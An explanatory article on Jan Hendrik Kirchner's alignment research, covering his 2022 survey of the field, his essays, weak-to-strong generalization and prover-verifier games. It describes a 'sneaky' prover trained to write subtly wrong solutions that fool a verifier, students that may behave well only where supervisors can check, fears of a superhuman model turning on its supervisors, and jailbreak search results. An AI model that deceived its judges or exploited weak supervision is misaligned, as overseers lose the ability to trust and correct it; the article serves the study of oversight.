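# Jan Hendrik Kirchner on legibility, weak-to-strong generalization and automating alignment research

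## Kirchner's path into alignment, his 2022 study of the field and his essays

Jan Hendrik Kirchner is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He trained as a neuroscientist, worked at OpenAI, and now works at Anthropic. Most of his research is about how people can train and check AI systems that know more than they do. Nearly all of it is joint work. He co-wrote papers on weak-to-strong generalization (2023), in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, and on prover-verifier games (2024), which train a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. In 2026 he worked on AI agents that carry out alignment research.

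Kirchner was a doctoral student in computational neuroscience at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt, according to his old forum profile, where he writes as Jan. He studied the developing visual cortex, according to Foresight Institute's *Jan Kirchner*. In 2022 he took part in the sixth AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work on alignment projects. He then joined OpenAI's alignment team as a member of technical staff, the post he held when he talked about his career on Offspring Podcast's *Neuroscience, AI & OpenAI*. He probably left OpenAI in July or August 2024. The prover-verifier paper of July 2024 has a note reading "work done while at OpenAI" against some of its authors but not against him, so he was probably still on the staff when it came out. On 26 August, Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, listed him among the safety researchers who had quit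 after the heads of the company's Superalignment team resigned in May. Foresight Institute's undated page gives Anthropic as his employer but no starting date.

### The problem of supervision

Superalignment was OpenAI's attempt to solve alignment within four years for AI systems far more capable than people. The plan, which one of its two leaders discussed on AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), was to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then use it to solve the rest of the problem. The way developers train language models helps explain why the plan was so indirect.

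Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but has no particular tendency to be useful. Developers then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers that people have written. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The judge may be a person comparing two answers, or a second model trained to predict such comparisons.

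All of this depends on the judge. Training raises the score the judge gives an answer, but it improves the answer's actual quality only as far as the two agree. Where they disagree, the model gains by finding answers that look better than they are. A person can score a short recipe fairly accurately, but when reviewing thousands of lines of unfamiliar code, written by a system that programs better than they do, they may reward a hidden flaw because the code reads well. Leopold Aschenbrenner, later one of Kirchner's co-authors on weak-to-strong generalization, wrote in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* that today's methods rely on human supervision and that people will not be able to supervise superhuman models reliably.

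Some tasks avoid the problem because they have a ground truth, a set of known correct answers against which to score the output. Arithmetic exercises and programs with a complete set of tests have one, but a proposal for making a future AI system safe does not, and neither does most research before somebody has done it. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise AI systems on work they cannot easily judge unaided. Ground truth is still useful for studying these methods, because researchers can hide the correct answers from the supervisor during training and then use them to measure how well the supervision worked.

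### Mapping the field in 2022

Kirchner's first contribution to alignment was a survey of existing research in the field. The study, now titled *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), first appeared as *Understanding AI alignment research: A Systematic Analysis*. Alignment researchers exchange ideas quickly across forums, blogs and preprints, but Kirchner and his co-authors complained that this leaves newcomers with no overview of who is working on what.

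The team collected text from many sources during the AI Safety Camp and released it as a public dataset. They analyzed the two largest non-overlapping collections, 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a site where alignment researchers publish and discuss their work.

To sort these they first turned each article into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects close together. The model that did this, SPECTER, had learned from scientific papers and their citations. A second algorithm squeezed the embeddings down to two dimensions, so that the whole literature could appear as a map. The authors then applied k-means clustering. This method takes a number k from the user, places k centres among the points, assigns each article to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its articles, and repeats until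 nothing changes. It is trying to make the total squared distance between articles and their centres as small as possible. The authors set k to five, read through what had landed in each group, and gave the groups names:

- agent alignment, on systems that act in an environment
- alignment foundations, on the basic concepts and the mathematics
- tool alignment, on systems such as language models that turn an input into an output
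- AI governance
- value alignment, on learning what people prefer

The five groups are weaker evidence about the field's structure than a clean coloured map suggests. K-means returns as many clusters as the user asks for, even on evenly scattered noise. The total distance can't settle the right number by itself, because it keeps shrinking as k grows and reaches zero when every article has its own cluster. Analysts usually look for the point where adding another cluster stops helping much, which takes some judgement. Kirchner and his co-authors accepted that their choice was partly subjective and called their labels "putative", and an appendix to the study uses different names for the clusters. An embedding model trained on scientific papers may also separate forum posts from preprints partly because people write them differently. The clustering is decent evidence that articles within a group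 resemble one another, but it can't establish that alignment has five natural branches, and it doesn't measure whether a branch is making progress.

The second half of the study is more immediately useful. Kirchner and his co-authors trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from other papers that alignment research cites, and reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75. This means that if you pick one paper from each group at random, the classifier has a 75% chance of giving the alignment paper the higher score, compared with 50% for guessing. The task was hard, since papers that alignment researchers cite are often close to alignment themselves. Still, with that error rate, the classifier is good for drawing up a reading list that a person then prunes, but not for deciding what belongs to the field.

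The classifier helped the team catch a mistake in its own data. The first count seemed to show alignment papers on arXiv becoming rarer in recent years, which surprised everyone involved. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* explains that the decline was spurious and that the team corrected it in the published dataset with articles the classifier had helped them find. The team also found that the number of articles on the Alignment Forum grew rapidly up to 2022. Six researchers had more than 60 articles each, while most had only a few. This growth should be discounted somewhat as a measure of the field's growth, because the forum opened only in 2018 and part of the rise may just be researchers taking up a new place to publish.

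### Tools for alignment researchers, and an objection

The camp team also planned to fine-tune language models on the dataset and build tools to speed up alignment research. In March 2022 they sent out a survey asking researchers how they worked and what they wanted. They hoped to have interfaces, data and engineers ready when the next strong model arrived, so that alignment researchers would get the first six months' benefit. They worried that the same tools could speed up AI development in general, so they decided to keep most of the project private and publish only the text data.

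Twenty-two people answered. They spent most of their time reading, talking to colleagues, writing and brainstorming. Several said conversation was the most valuable thing they did, though it took up little of their week; one estimated under 2 per cent of working time and another perhaps 5 per cent. The most popular tool offered was a simulated version of a favourite alignment researcher who would comment on drafts. Summaries of the literature were also popular, but there was little interest in a mirror forum with posts and comments written by GPT-3, then the leading language model.

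The complaints are more informative than the wish list. One respondent, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network), spent 70 to 75 per cent of their working time coding and debugging. Another had produced more ideas than anyone could organise. A third struggled to think of concrete experiments that would advance the theory rather than replace it, and a fourth said the biggest obstacle was not knowing whether an idea was any good. The survey's percentages mean little with only 22 volunteers, and the team had told respondents to assume that the proposed tools would work, which makes any tool look more useful. The team also used GPT-3 to help summarise the free-text answers.

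A researcher who trains others in alignment objected to projects of this kind. He argued that most people who set out to build the tools have almost no experience of the hard problems the tools are supposed to help with, and often build tools to avoid those problems. He compared them to founders who sell software to biologists without having worked in a laboratory. He thought user studies would help a little but would not make up for the missing experience. In his own work, he said, a program that generates random ideas is no use because he already has plenty. A better coding environment saves some time, but coding an experiment takes him hours or days, while working out which experiment is worth running takes weeks or months. A theorem prover can show him that a definition fails to deliver the result he wants, but not how close he was.

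He thought tools could plausibly double the speed of research, and that a five- or tenfold gain was possible on an optimistic view. But he argued that as long as the essential thinking passes through a person, that person limits how much tools can speed up the work. He advised people who want to build such tools to do alignment research first, and then to build ones that display what good researchers keep in their heads.

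One of the people behind the survey replied in the comments and conceded most of this. He had already taken six months away from building tools to do his own research, and doubted that was enough. He proposed alternating between research and building tools to remove his own bottlenecks, so that there would always be at least one real user. He was aiming for a tenfold gain and said he was still working out when he should give up. Another commenter defended even the random-idea generator, on the grounds that loosely relevant noise can help someone who is stuck without taking up a colleague's time.

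The reply answers the charge of inexperience, at least as a plan, but it does not raise the ceiling. The survey partly supports both sides. The interpretability researcher who spent most of the time coding would have gained a great deal from a good coding assistant, while the respondent who could not tell good ideas from bad would have gained almost nothing. The value of such an assistant therefore depends largely on which kind of alignment research one thinks matters. An AI system that does the thinking would get past the ceiling, but somebody would then have to judge its thinking, which is the supervision problem again.

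### The newsletter

Kirchner also writes a newsletter, now titled *On Brains, Minds, And Their Possible Uses*, at the address universalprior. Its archive has a gap from January 2023 to June 2025, and he has joked about not being allowed to write about the secrets at work. Two of the essays he wrote after returning in 2025 take positions on alignment.

In *Making of IAN v2* (2025) he describes building an AI assistant modelled on himself. The first version, in 2021, was a language model he had fine-tuned on ten years of his own writing. It took 20 seconds to produce a short paragraph that might not make sense, and it stopped working when he lost free access to the hardware. The second version uses no fine-tuning. An AI agent wrote a report on each topic in his old notes, separating observations from inferences and linking every observation to its source. When he writes corrections in his journal,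 the system proposes changes to the reports, and he accepts or rejects them one at a time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then works from the whole collection with instructions to act as "IAN v2".

Kirchner calls this an exercise in alignment with an unusually clear target. AI companies train their models towards vague notions of what a broad range of people would want, while IAN v2 has to suit only him. So he uses different methods: a prompt that changes with his circumstances, a large store of facts about his preferences, and corrections he makes as he goes. In a footnote he grants that "alignment" did not originally mean this, and that the exercise has nothing to do with stopping AI from killing everyone. His only defense of the usage is that it is close to how people now use the word.

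The supervision problem hardly arises here, because Kirchner is the authority on what he wants. He reports accepting more than 95 per cent of the system's proposed changes and takes that as a sign of a good model, which it may well be. But he built the system because his memory is poor, and he values it for recalling details that he cannot. On those details, a high acceptance rate shows only that the changes looked right to him. The links to the original notes are a better safeguard, since he can follow them to check the details.

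The other essay, *Thoughts on AI Ontology*, replies to *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025), a widely read essay on what sort of thing an AI assistant is. Kirchner also posted his reply on the forum LessWrong, as Jan, in *Jan's Shortform*. As he summarises *the void*, a base model learns to continue text by modelling whoever might have written it. Developers then asked such models to continue the words of a helpful AI assistant, a character that did not yet exist in the training data. A few instructions and some training defined this character only loosely, and later models filled in the rest from what people wrote about AI, including a large literature by safety researchers predicting that AI would turn on its makers.

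Kirchner likes the essay and shares its starting point. He had himself written about language models as simulators of many characters, and he still finds the idea productive for base models. He disagrees mainly about post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. He thinks that enough reinforcement learning "actually creates new circuitry", meaning new internal mechanisms for carrying out a computation. It would be convenient, he writes, if post-training only strengthened some parts of the base model and weakened others, because the simulator picture would then carry over with small adjustments.

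Kirchner responds to two reasons he supposes nostalgebraist has for thinking otherwise. The first is that post-training is short compared with pretraining. Kirchner replies that this may have been true a year or two earlier but was ceasing to be. The second is that users can fairly easily jailbreak a model, or talk it out of its trained character, which suggests that training changed it only superficially. Kirchner replies that a defender must prepare for every attack, while an attacker needs only one that works. He cites a result from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, which found that cutting the probability p of a random jailbreak tenfold added only a constant amount to the time human testers needed to find one, so search time grows roughly as log(1/p). On this view, training can change a model a great deal and a persistent user can still jailbreak it.

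His evidence for the new circuitry is weaker. He writes that when researchers look inside a model answering a question about restaurants in San Francisco's Mission district, they find a circuit about restaurants and the Mission, and no sign of a network predicting what a helpful AI would say. Nostalgebraist asked which results he meant and offered several that suggest the opposite. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have certain biases, and internal features that responded to descriptions of those biases also became active at the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Those features helped cause the biased behaviour. In other work, models fine-tuned to write insecure code began to misbehave in unrelated ways, as if their whole character had shifted. A second commenter, Garrett Baker, doubted that interpretability methods were yet precise enough to distinguish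 the two explanations. He also asked to what extent any new structures would be built from old ones, and how much reinforcement learning counts as a lot.

Judging by that exchange, Kirchner's stronger claim is a reasonable hypothesis, but no public result supports it. Nostalgebraist's examples are good evidence that models represent the assistant as a character and that this representation affects their behavior. The examples do not rule out that reinforcement learning adds something new, and nostalgebraist agreed that there was no comparable evidence of a model representing itself as a predictor.

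This strongly affects how accurate supervision needs to be. If post-training mostly selects a character that pretraining has already supplied, a rough signal from a fallible judge might be enough to select a good one. If long reinforcement learning builds new mechanisms in the model, the judge's scores, including the mistaken ones, shape those mechanisms.

Kirchner's 2026 essays are mostly about other subjects. In *On the digit game* he makes a general point about research method, that small-scale observations are a guide to large-scale ones only when the same process generates both. *On Slop* is closer to his work. Readers had complained about machine-sounding prose in his posts, which he drafts with Claude, and he tried to fix it by measurement. He first had a model pick the best of five rewrites of a paragraph, but he thought its choice was worse than the original. He then split the judging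 between a mechanical detector of stock phrasing and a panel of model critics, each looking for one kind of faulty reasoning, and had the writing model revise until the text passed both. In a blind test on 40 new paragraphs, he clearly preferred the results to a frontier model's single attempt, and preferred them to the human originals about half the time.

He offers this as a small piece of evidence that AI can improve at tasks that depend on taste, against the writer Nathan Lambert's argument that automated research is too narrow to produce a rapid takeoff in AI progress. The evidence is limited because there was only one judge, who had also designed the system. Kirchner himself points out that the system worked in a setting where he could quickly tell whether he liked a paragraph, which is how he noticed that the first grader was choosing badly. He writes that errors are hard to catch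 where evaluation is difficult or expensive, and that in alignment research they could be catastrophic. He calls finding better ways to supervise such "fuzzy tasks" a high priority.

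## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

In 2023 no AI system was better than people across the board, so researchers could not directly test how well people would supervise one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) instead used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. Kirchner is one of the paper's twelve authors. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, credits Collin Burns with the idea.

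### The three training runs

For each task the team trained three models:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on ground truth labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled examples it had not trained on, mistakes included, and the team fine-tuned a large model on those labels. This is the strong student.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on ground truth, to see how well it could do with perfect labels. This is the ceiling.

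All were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. The team then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60 per cent of test questions right, the student 80 and the ceiling 90. The student has closed 20 points of the 30-point gap, so PGR is 20/30, or 0.67. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0.

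PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gap. Going from 88 to 89 per cent under a ceiling of 90 gives a PGR of 0.5, which a small measurement error would change a lot. Researchers also need ground truth to calculate PGR, and they won't have it for the tasks that matter most. Burns and his co-authors checked their methods against ground truth many times during development, which risks tuning the methods to the test. As a safeguard, they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks.

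### Language, chess and reward modelling

The team turned 22 standard language datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer to a science question is correct. With ordinary fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels, PGR was above 0.2 even when the supervisor was very small and the student very large. PGR rose with the size of either model and was often above 0.5 for the largest students.

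In the chess task, the model read the moves of a game and had to write the best next move. PGR was near 0 with the smallest supervisors but could pass 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap. The pretraining data included chess games, so large models could solve some puzzles without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning them on a much weaker model's labels sometimes made them worse. Another method, bootstrapping, uses the supervisor to train a slightly larger model, which then labels examples for the next size up. This improved PGR in chess, particularly for the largest students, but it did little for the language tasks and nothing for reward modelling.

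Of the three tasks, reward modelling is the closest to how companies train assistants. It trains a model to predict which of two answers a person preferred, and that model then serves as the judge in reinforcement learning. PGR on this task was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. First training the student on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, raised PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. The "ground truth" labels are human raters' choices, so even the ceiling reflects the raters' mistakes.

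In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) said that reward modelling was the task he really cared about and that it had gone less well than the team hoped. He took this as some evidence that training on human preferences will not scale to models smarter than the people rating them. He added that this was an analogy, not proof, because people differ from small models.

### Why a student can beat its supervisor, or copy it

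The hopeful explanation is that the student already has most of the ability it needs. A model that can write complicated code should have some internal sense of whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which ability to use, and rough labels may be enough for that.

Whether the student can outperform its supervisor depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. If the supervisor gets 40 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong at random, the right answer is still the most common label for any type of question, and a student with enough examples will learn to give it. But if the supervisor always gets long questions wrong, the student can learn that pattern and fit the labels better than it would by answering correctly. Because fine-tuning rewards a close fit to the labels, ordinary training with unlimited data should end in perfect imitation and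 a PGR of 0.

Burns and colleagues tested two extreme kinds of label error, using simple classifiers built on a language model's internal features. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes and barely improved on it. When the team instead flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student was far more accurate than the labels it was trained on. How much a student improves on its supervisor can therefore depend on the kind of errors in the labels as well as how many there are.

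The main experiments fell between these extremes. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have been copying some errors. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer errors. When the gap between the models was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then began to fall before it had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by 0.15 over training to the end, but finding that point requires ground-truth labels.

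The student's internal state may also contain correct answers that the student does not give. The team trained a simple classifier on ground truth labels to predict answers from the large model's internal state. The classifier was 72 per cent accurate on the base model and 78 per cent accurate after the model was fine-tuned on the weak labels, compared with 82 per cent for a model fully fine-tuned on ground truth. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to extract from the model's internal state.

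### The auxiliary confidence loss

A loss is the number that training tries to reduce, usually a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the labels. To make the student less likely to copy mistakes, the team added a second term that favours its own answers:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the probability the student gives to "yes" on question x, w(x) is the supervisor's probability, and f̂(x) is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from its target. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

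This is the same as training on a blended target, (1 − α) · w(x) + α · f̂(x). Say the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of w(x) = 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to f̂(x) = 1. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Training on the supervisor's label alone would pull the student's probability down towards 0.3, but the blended target raises it slightly.

The added term rewards confidence whether or not the student is right. It helps if the student is more accurate than the supervisor where they disagree, and otherwise entrenches errors. Because the team had balanced the datasets so that about half the answers were "yes", they could set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch rounded up. With unbalanced data, they would have had to estimate the proportion of "yes" answers from the supervisor's labels.

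On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. (The paper's introduction gives a higher starting point, about 0.5, for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor.) OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), places the resulting model somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it is further from GPT-4 than a PGR of 0.8 may suggest. Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss, and on some datasets it made no difference or worsened results. It did not work on the ChatGPT preference data. The rounding step is also practical only when there are a few possible answers, so the method doesn't extend easily to tasks where the model has to generate text.

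EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the language experiment with open models, using the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Llama 3 outperformed Qwen1.5 on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of them, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). The loss had also done little for models of this size in the original experiment. The basic effect looks solid, but outsiders could not test the very large models that produced the 2023 paper's most impressive number.

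### How well small models stand in for people

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists two important differences between the experiment and the real problem. One is that copying the supervisor may be much easier when the supervisor is human. Language models learn from human writing to predict what people will say, and they get very good at it, but nothing in pretraining teaches a large model to predict a small one's mistakes. To see how much this matters, the team added a sentence to each question giving the supervisor's label, which made copying trivial. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

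This is the most worrying result in the paper. The test is extreme, because a future model would not be given the human's answer, but a model that can reliably predict that answer is in nearly the same position.

The other difference is that pretraining data already contains human-level work on tasks like these, but no text showing people doing superhuman work. With only five worked examples in the prompt, the largest models were competitive with fine-tuned ones on many of the language tasks, so the weak labels may have done little more than draw out what the models had already learned. The team partly addressed this with an experiment in which AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs for a model that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet was 56.6 per cent accurate, the student reached 64.2, and the ceiling was 74.9, which gives a PGR of 0.42. Familiarity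 with labelled examples therefore can't be the whole explanation, although recognising objects in photographs is still a task people do easily.

Some readers doubted that anyone would train a superhuman model this way, because if people cannot tell which of two actions is better, their labels are close to guesses. These readers thought it would make more sense to train the model to follow instructions on tasks that people understand, and then tell it what they want. Ansh Radhakrishnan, an alignment researcher, similarly proposed on the Alignment Forum training the model in difficult fields where people can judge the work well, perhaps cryptography, and hoping that its good behaviour carries over to alignment research. Both ideas avoid bad labels, but they still rely on the model generalizing to a field where people struggle to check its work.

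Leike calls this a "leap of faith on generalization" and says he is not a fan of taking it, because a superhuman model would probably understand when its supervisors could no longer check its work, and that would be a natural moment for it to turn on them. He would rather use weak-to-strong training alongside scalable oversight, for example by comparing a model's claims with those of copies trained this way. He also points out that the team did not study what happens when another model optimizes hard against a reward model trained on weak labels, as it would in reinforcement learning.

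The 2023 experiments did not address deception. The authors assumed that base models have no long-term goals of their own and so are not already deceiving anyone. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) looked for students that behave well where the supervisor is knowledgeable and badly where it is not. It found such behaviour, which increased with the capability gap between the models. However, larger students also received a higher share of wrong labels on questions they knew the answers to. The study could not fully separate the effect of these labels from active deception, though the labels seem the simpler explanation.

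Leike argued in 2024 that getting models to use their full abilities would also go a long way towards solving deception, because a monitor that did so should catch a similarly capable agent. This holds only if bad behaviour is easier to detect than to hide and the monitor isn't deceptive itself.

### Theory and results since 2024

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, extended an earlier result by Charikar and colleagues that puts a number on the student's gain. In its simplest form, which measures everything in average squared differences, it reads:

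student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them

The geometric explanation treats the functions the student could learn as a region with no dents or holes, which contains the correct function but not the supervisor's. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the supervisor's function, and that point must be closer to the correct function than the supervisor's was. The student gains because it can't reproduce some of the supervisor's mistakes. If it could reproduce them all, the disagreement would be zero and so would the guaranteed gain. The guarantee no longer holds if the correct function lies outside the region, and a student that disagrees with its supervisor may then be wrong.

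Other theoretical work fits the 2023 observations. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that a student is held back by errors on what it could learn but its supervisor cannot. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses a small image network and finds that, with plentiful data, the student improves early in training and then gets worse. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its framework, ordinary training on weak labels does not converge on the right answer, however much data there is, because the labels are biased.

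The student can also do worse than its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image models on photographs corrupted in 19 ways and found this for 11 of them. This matters because people would most want to rely on a superhuman model in unfamiliar situations.

Several newer methods try to improve the supervision. In mathematics, removing wrong labels tends to remove the hard questions too, so *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) improves the labels and the questions together, and reaches a PGR of 1 with some models. *Trust Functions* (2026) learns which of the supervisor's labels to rely on.

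Work in 2026 has moved towards models that reason at length. *Allspark* (2026) describes recent methods as often transferring what a weak model has learned instead of everything it does. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares a small model before and after reinforcement learning, adds the difference to a large model's predictions, and trains the large model on the result. After training only on mathematics, the large model rose from 38.9 to 56.5 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions on which the trained small model scored 51.8. Copying the trained small model directly raised the large model to 54.4, so most of the gain did not depend on the new method. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) uses the small model's change to adjust a training signal that comes from an automatic check of the answers. Methods that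 rely on such a check are useful for making models better at mathematics, but they are less informative about the original problem, in which nobody has a reliable check.

Researchers working by hand have made slow progress on human preferences. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Kirchner, report that two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat preference task and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The models and data differ from those of 2023, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they give no sign that the earlier methods had solved reward modelling. AI agents later reached 0.97 on the same task, although one of their best methods gave no clear gain when the team tried it on a production model.

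## Training a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check

Weak-to-strong training tries to get good work out of a strong model despite a poor judge. In 2024, Kirchner, Yining Chen and four co-authors at OpenAI tried instead to make the judge's job easier. Kirchner and Chen shared first authorship of the paper.

They started from a problem with the obvious way to train a model on maths, which is to reward it whenever its final answer is right. When the team did this with grade-school word problems, accuracy rose a great deal. But the solutions grew longer, because the model began solving each question in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible even when the answer was correct. The team gave paid contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each of a set of solutions from different stages of training was valid. On the later solutions, the contractors were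 slower and made nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The decline was steepest on questions the model could not reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

The reward depended only on the final answer, so nothing in training kept the steps readable. The team uses "legibility" to mean how easily a person or another trusted system can check whether an output is correct. Measuring legibility directly requires asking people, which is slow, so the team trained for a stand-in called checkability. A model's solutions are checkable if a verifier accepts the correct ones and rejects the incorrect ones, including those written to deceive it.

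### The game and its theorem

The method adapts a game that Anil, Zhang and colleagues designed for yes-or-no questions in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). One neural network, the prover, sends a message about the question to a second network, the verifier, which then answers. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover for getting the verifier to answer yes, even when the correct answer is no. In one example, the question is whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the sign, and the verifier learned to reject coordinates that pointed to anything else.

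A reliable verifier has two properties, which Anil and colleagues took from the theory of interactive proofs:

- Completeness: some prover can always convince the verifier when the right answer is yes.
- Soundness: no prover can convince it when the right answer is no.

The order of play matters. If the prover has to commit to a strategy first, its best choice is to send messages that carry no information about the answer, because the verifier would use anything informative against it. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, then the game's equilibria are exactly the complete and sound strategies. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies that no player would gain by changing, given the order of play.)

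A maths problem has many possible answers, so the prover has to choose one as well as argue for it. Kirchner, Chen and their co-authors therefore gave the prover two roles. In both, it tries to write solutions that the verifier accepts, but it aims for correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. Completeness now requires the helpful prover to solve every problem and the verifier to accept all of the prover's solutions. Soundness requires the verifier to reject every incorrect solution that any prover could write.

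Their Theorem 1 proves that if the verifier commits first, the verifier and the helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they belong to an equilibrium. Most of the proof follows from the fact that neither prover can gain by changing its solutions at an equilibrium. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it would gain by switching to a correct solution. If the verifier would accept some incorrect solution, the sneaky prover would gain by submitting it.

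Real models break several of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem's provers can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions, but a language model can represent only some functions and samples its text at random. The proof also relies on a verifier that can classify every solution perfectly, which is a demanding requirement for a small model. In the experiments, the verifier doesn't truly commit first, because the team retrains it between rounds in response to what the provers wrote. Even if these assumptions held, the theorem describes the equilibrium without showing that training will reach it.

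### One round of training

Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the prover had about a thousand times the verifier's pretraining compute. The problems came from GSM, a standard grade-school maths dataset, which the team enlarged using ChatGPT. The team trained the prover on half the problems and the verifier on the other half.

Each round starts with the verifier. It learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, much as a reward model learns from pairs of answers. When one solution is correct and the other is not, the main part of its loss is

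−log σ(V(correct) − V(incorrect))

where V is the verifier's score and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the correct solution scores 2 points more than the incorrect one, σ(2) is about 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points less, the loss is about 2.13. A second, smaller term keeps the scores centred near zero.

In the first round, the verifier trains on solutions from the prover as it was before any of this training. Later rounds mix in solutions from earlier provers, including sneaky ones, so each new verifier trains on labelled examples of the tricks that fooled earlier verifiers. The training data always contains equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The team restarts both models from the same weights every round, so only the verifier's training data changes.

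The prover then trains by reinforcement learning against the fixed verifier. One model plays both the helpful and the sneaky prover, depending on the prompt. The sneaky prompt sets a "dishonest mode" and calls for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly to help the user study.

The main reward is called signed relative convincingness. The team takes a batch of solutions to one problem and subtracts the average verifier score from each. Any solution at or below zero then earns −1. Above zero, a solution earns its score if its correctness suits the role, and loses that amount if it doesn't. With four solutions whose centred scores are 2, 1, 0 and −3, the rewards could be:

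| Centred score | Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | correct | 2 | −2 |
| 1 | incorrect | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | correct | −1 | −1 |
| −3 | incorrect | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover loses a point for the correct solution in the third row only because the verifier found it no more convincing than average. An incorrect solution scoring 0.5 would lose just half a point, so the prover can get a higher reward for a convincing incorrect solution than for an unconvincing correct one. This violates another assumption of Theorem 1, that any solution that suits the prover's role earns more than any that does not.

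The team also tried a reward that satisfies this assumption, called correctness-gated convincingness. It gives the prover the verifier's score when the solution's correctness matches the prover's role, and −2 otherwise. This reward worked less well. The sneaky prover quickly learned to write wrong solutions but took longer to make them convincing, and the number of steps it needed to fool the verifier did not rise consistently from round to round.

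The authors hypothesise that the two roles drifted into different styles, so the verifier could score well by recognising a style without learning to check the maths. To test this, they trained a very small classifier to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. With the main reward, its AUC got close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 (chance) throughout the last. With the correctness-gated reward, the two kinds of solution remained easy to separate. This supports the hypothesis, although the comparison was not quite even because the team had tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for the main reward and reused it for the other.

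### How hard the verifier became to fool

At first the sneaky prover easily found errors that the verifier would accept. One incorrect solution that scored well early in round 1 discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and speculated that the seller's relatives had put pressure on him. In later rounds the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find such errors.

The slowdown might have occurred because both roles shared one model, so the team trained separate provers, with no helpful role, to attack the verifiers from each round. These attacks also took longer against later verifiers, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. After round 0, no attack of up to 8,000 steps succeeded against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Some attackers could still fool a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute until round 4. The team calls its tests "far from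 complete". They show that fooling the verifier took longer for a few kinds of attacker, which is weaker than soundness, where no prover can fool the verifier.

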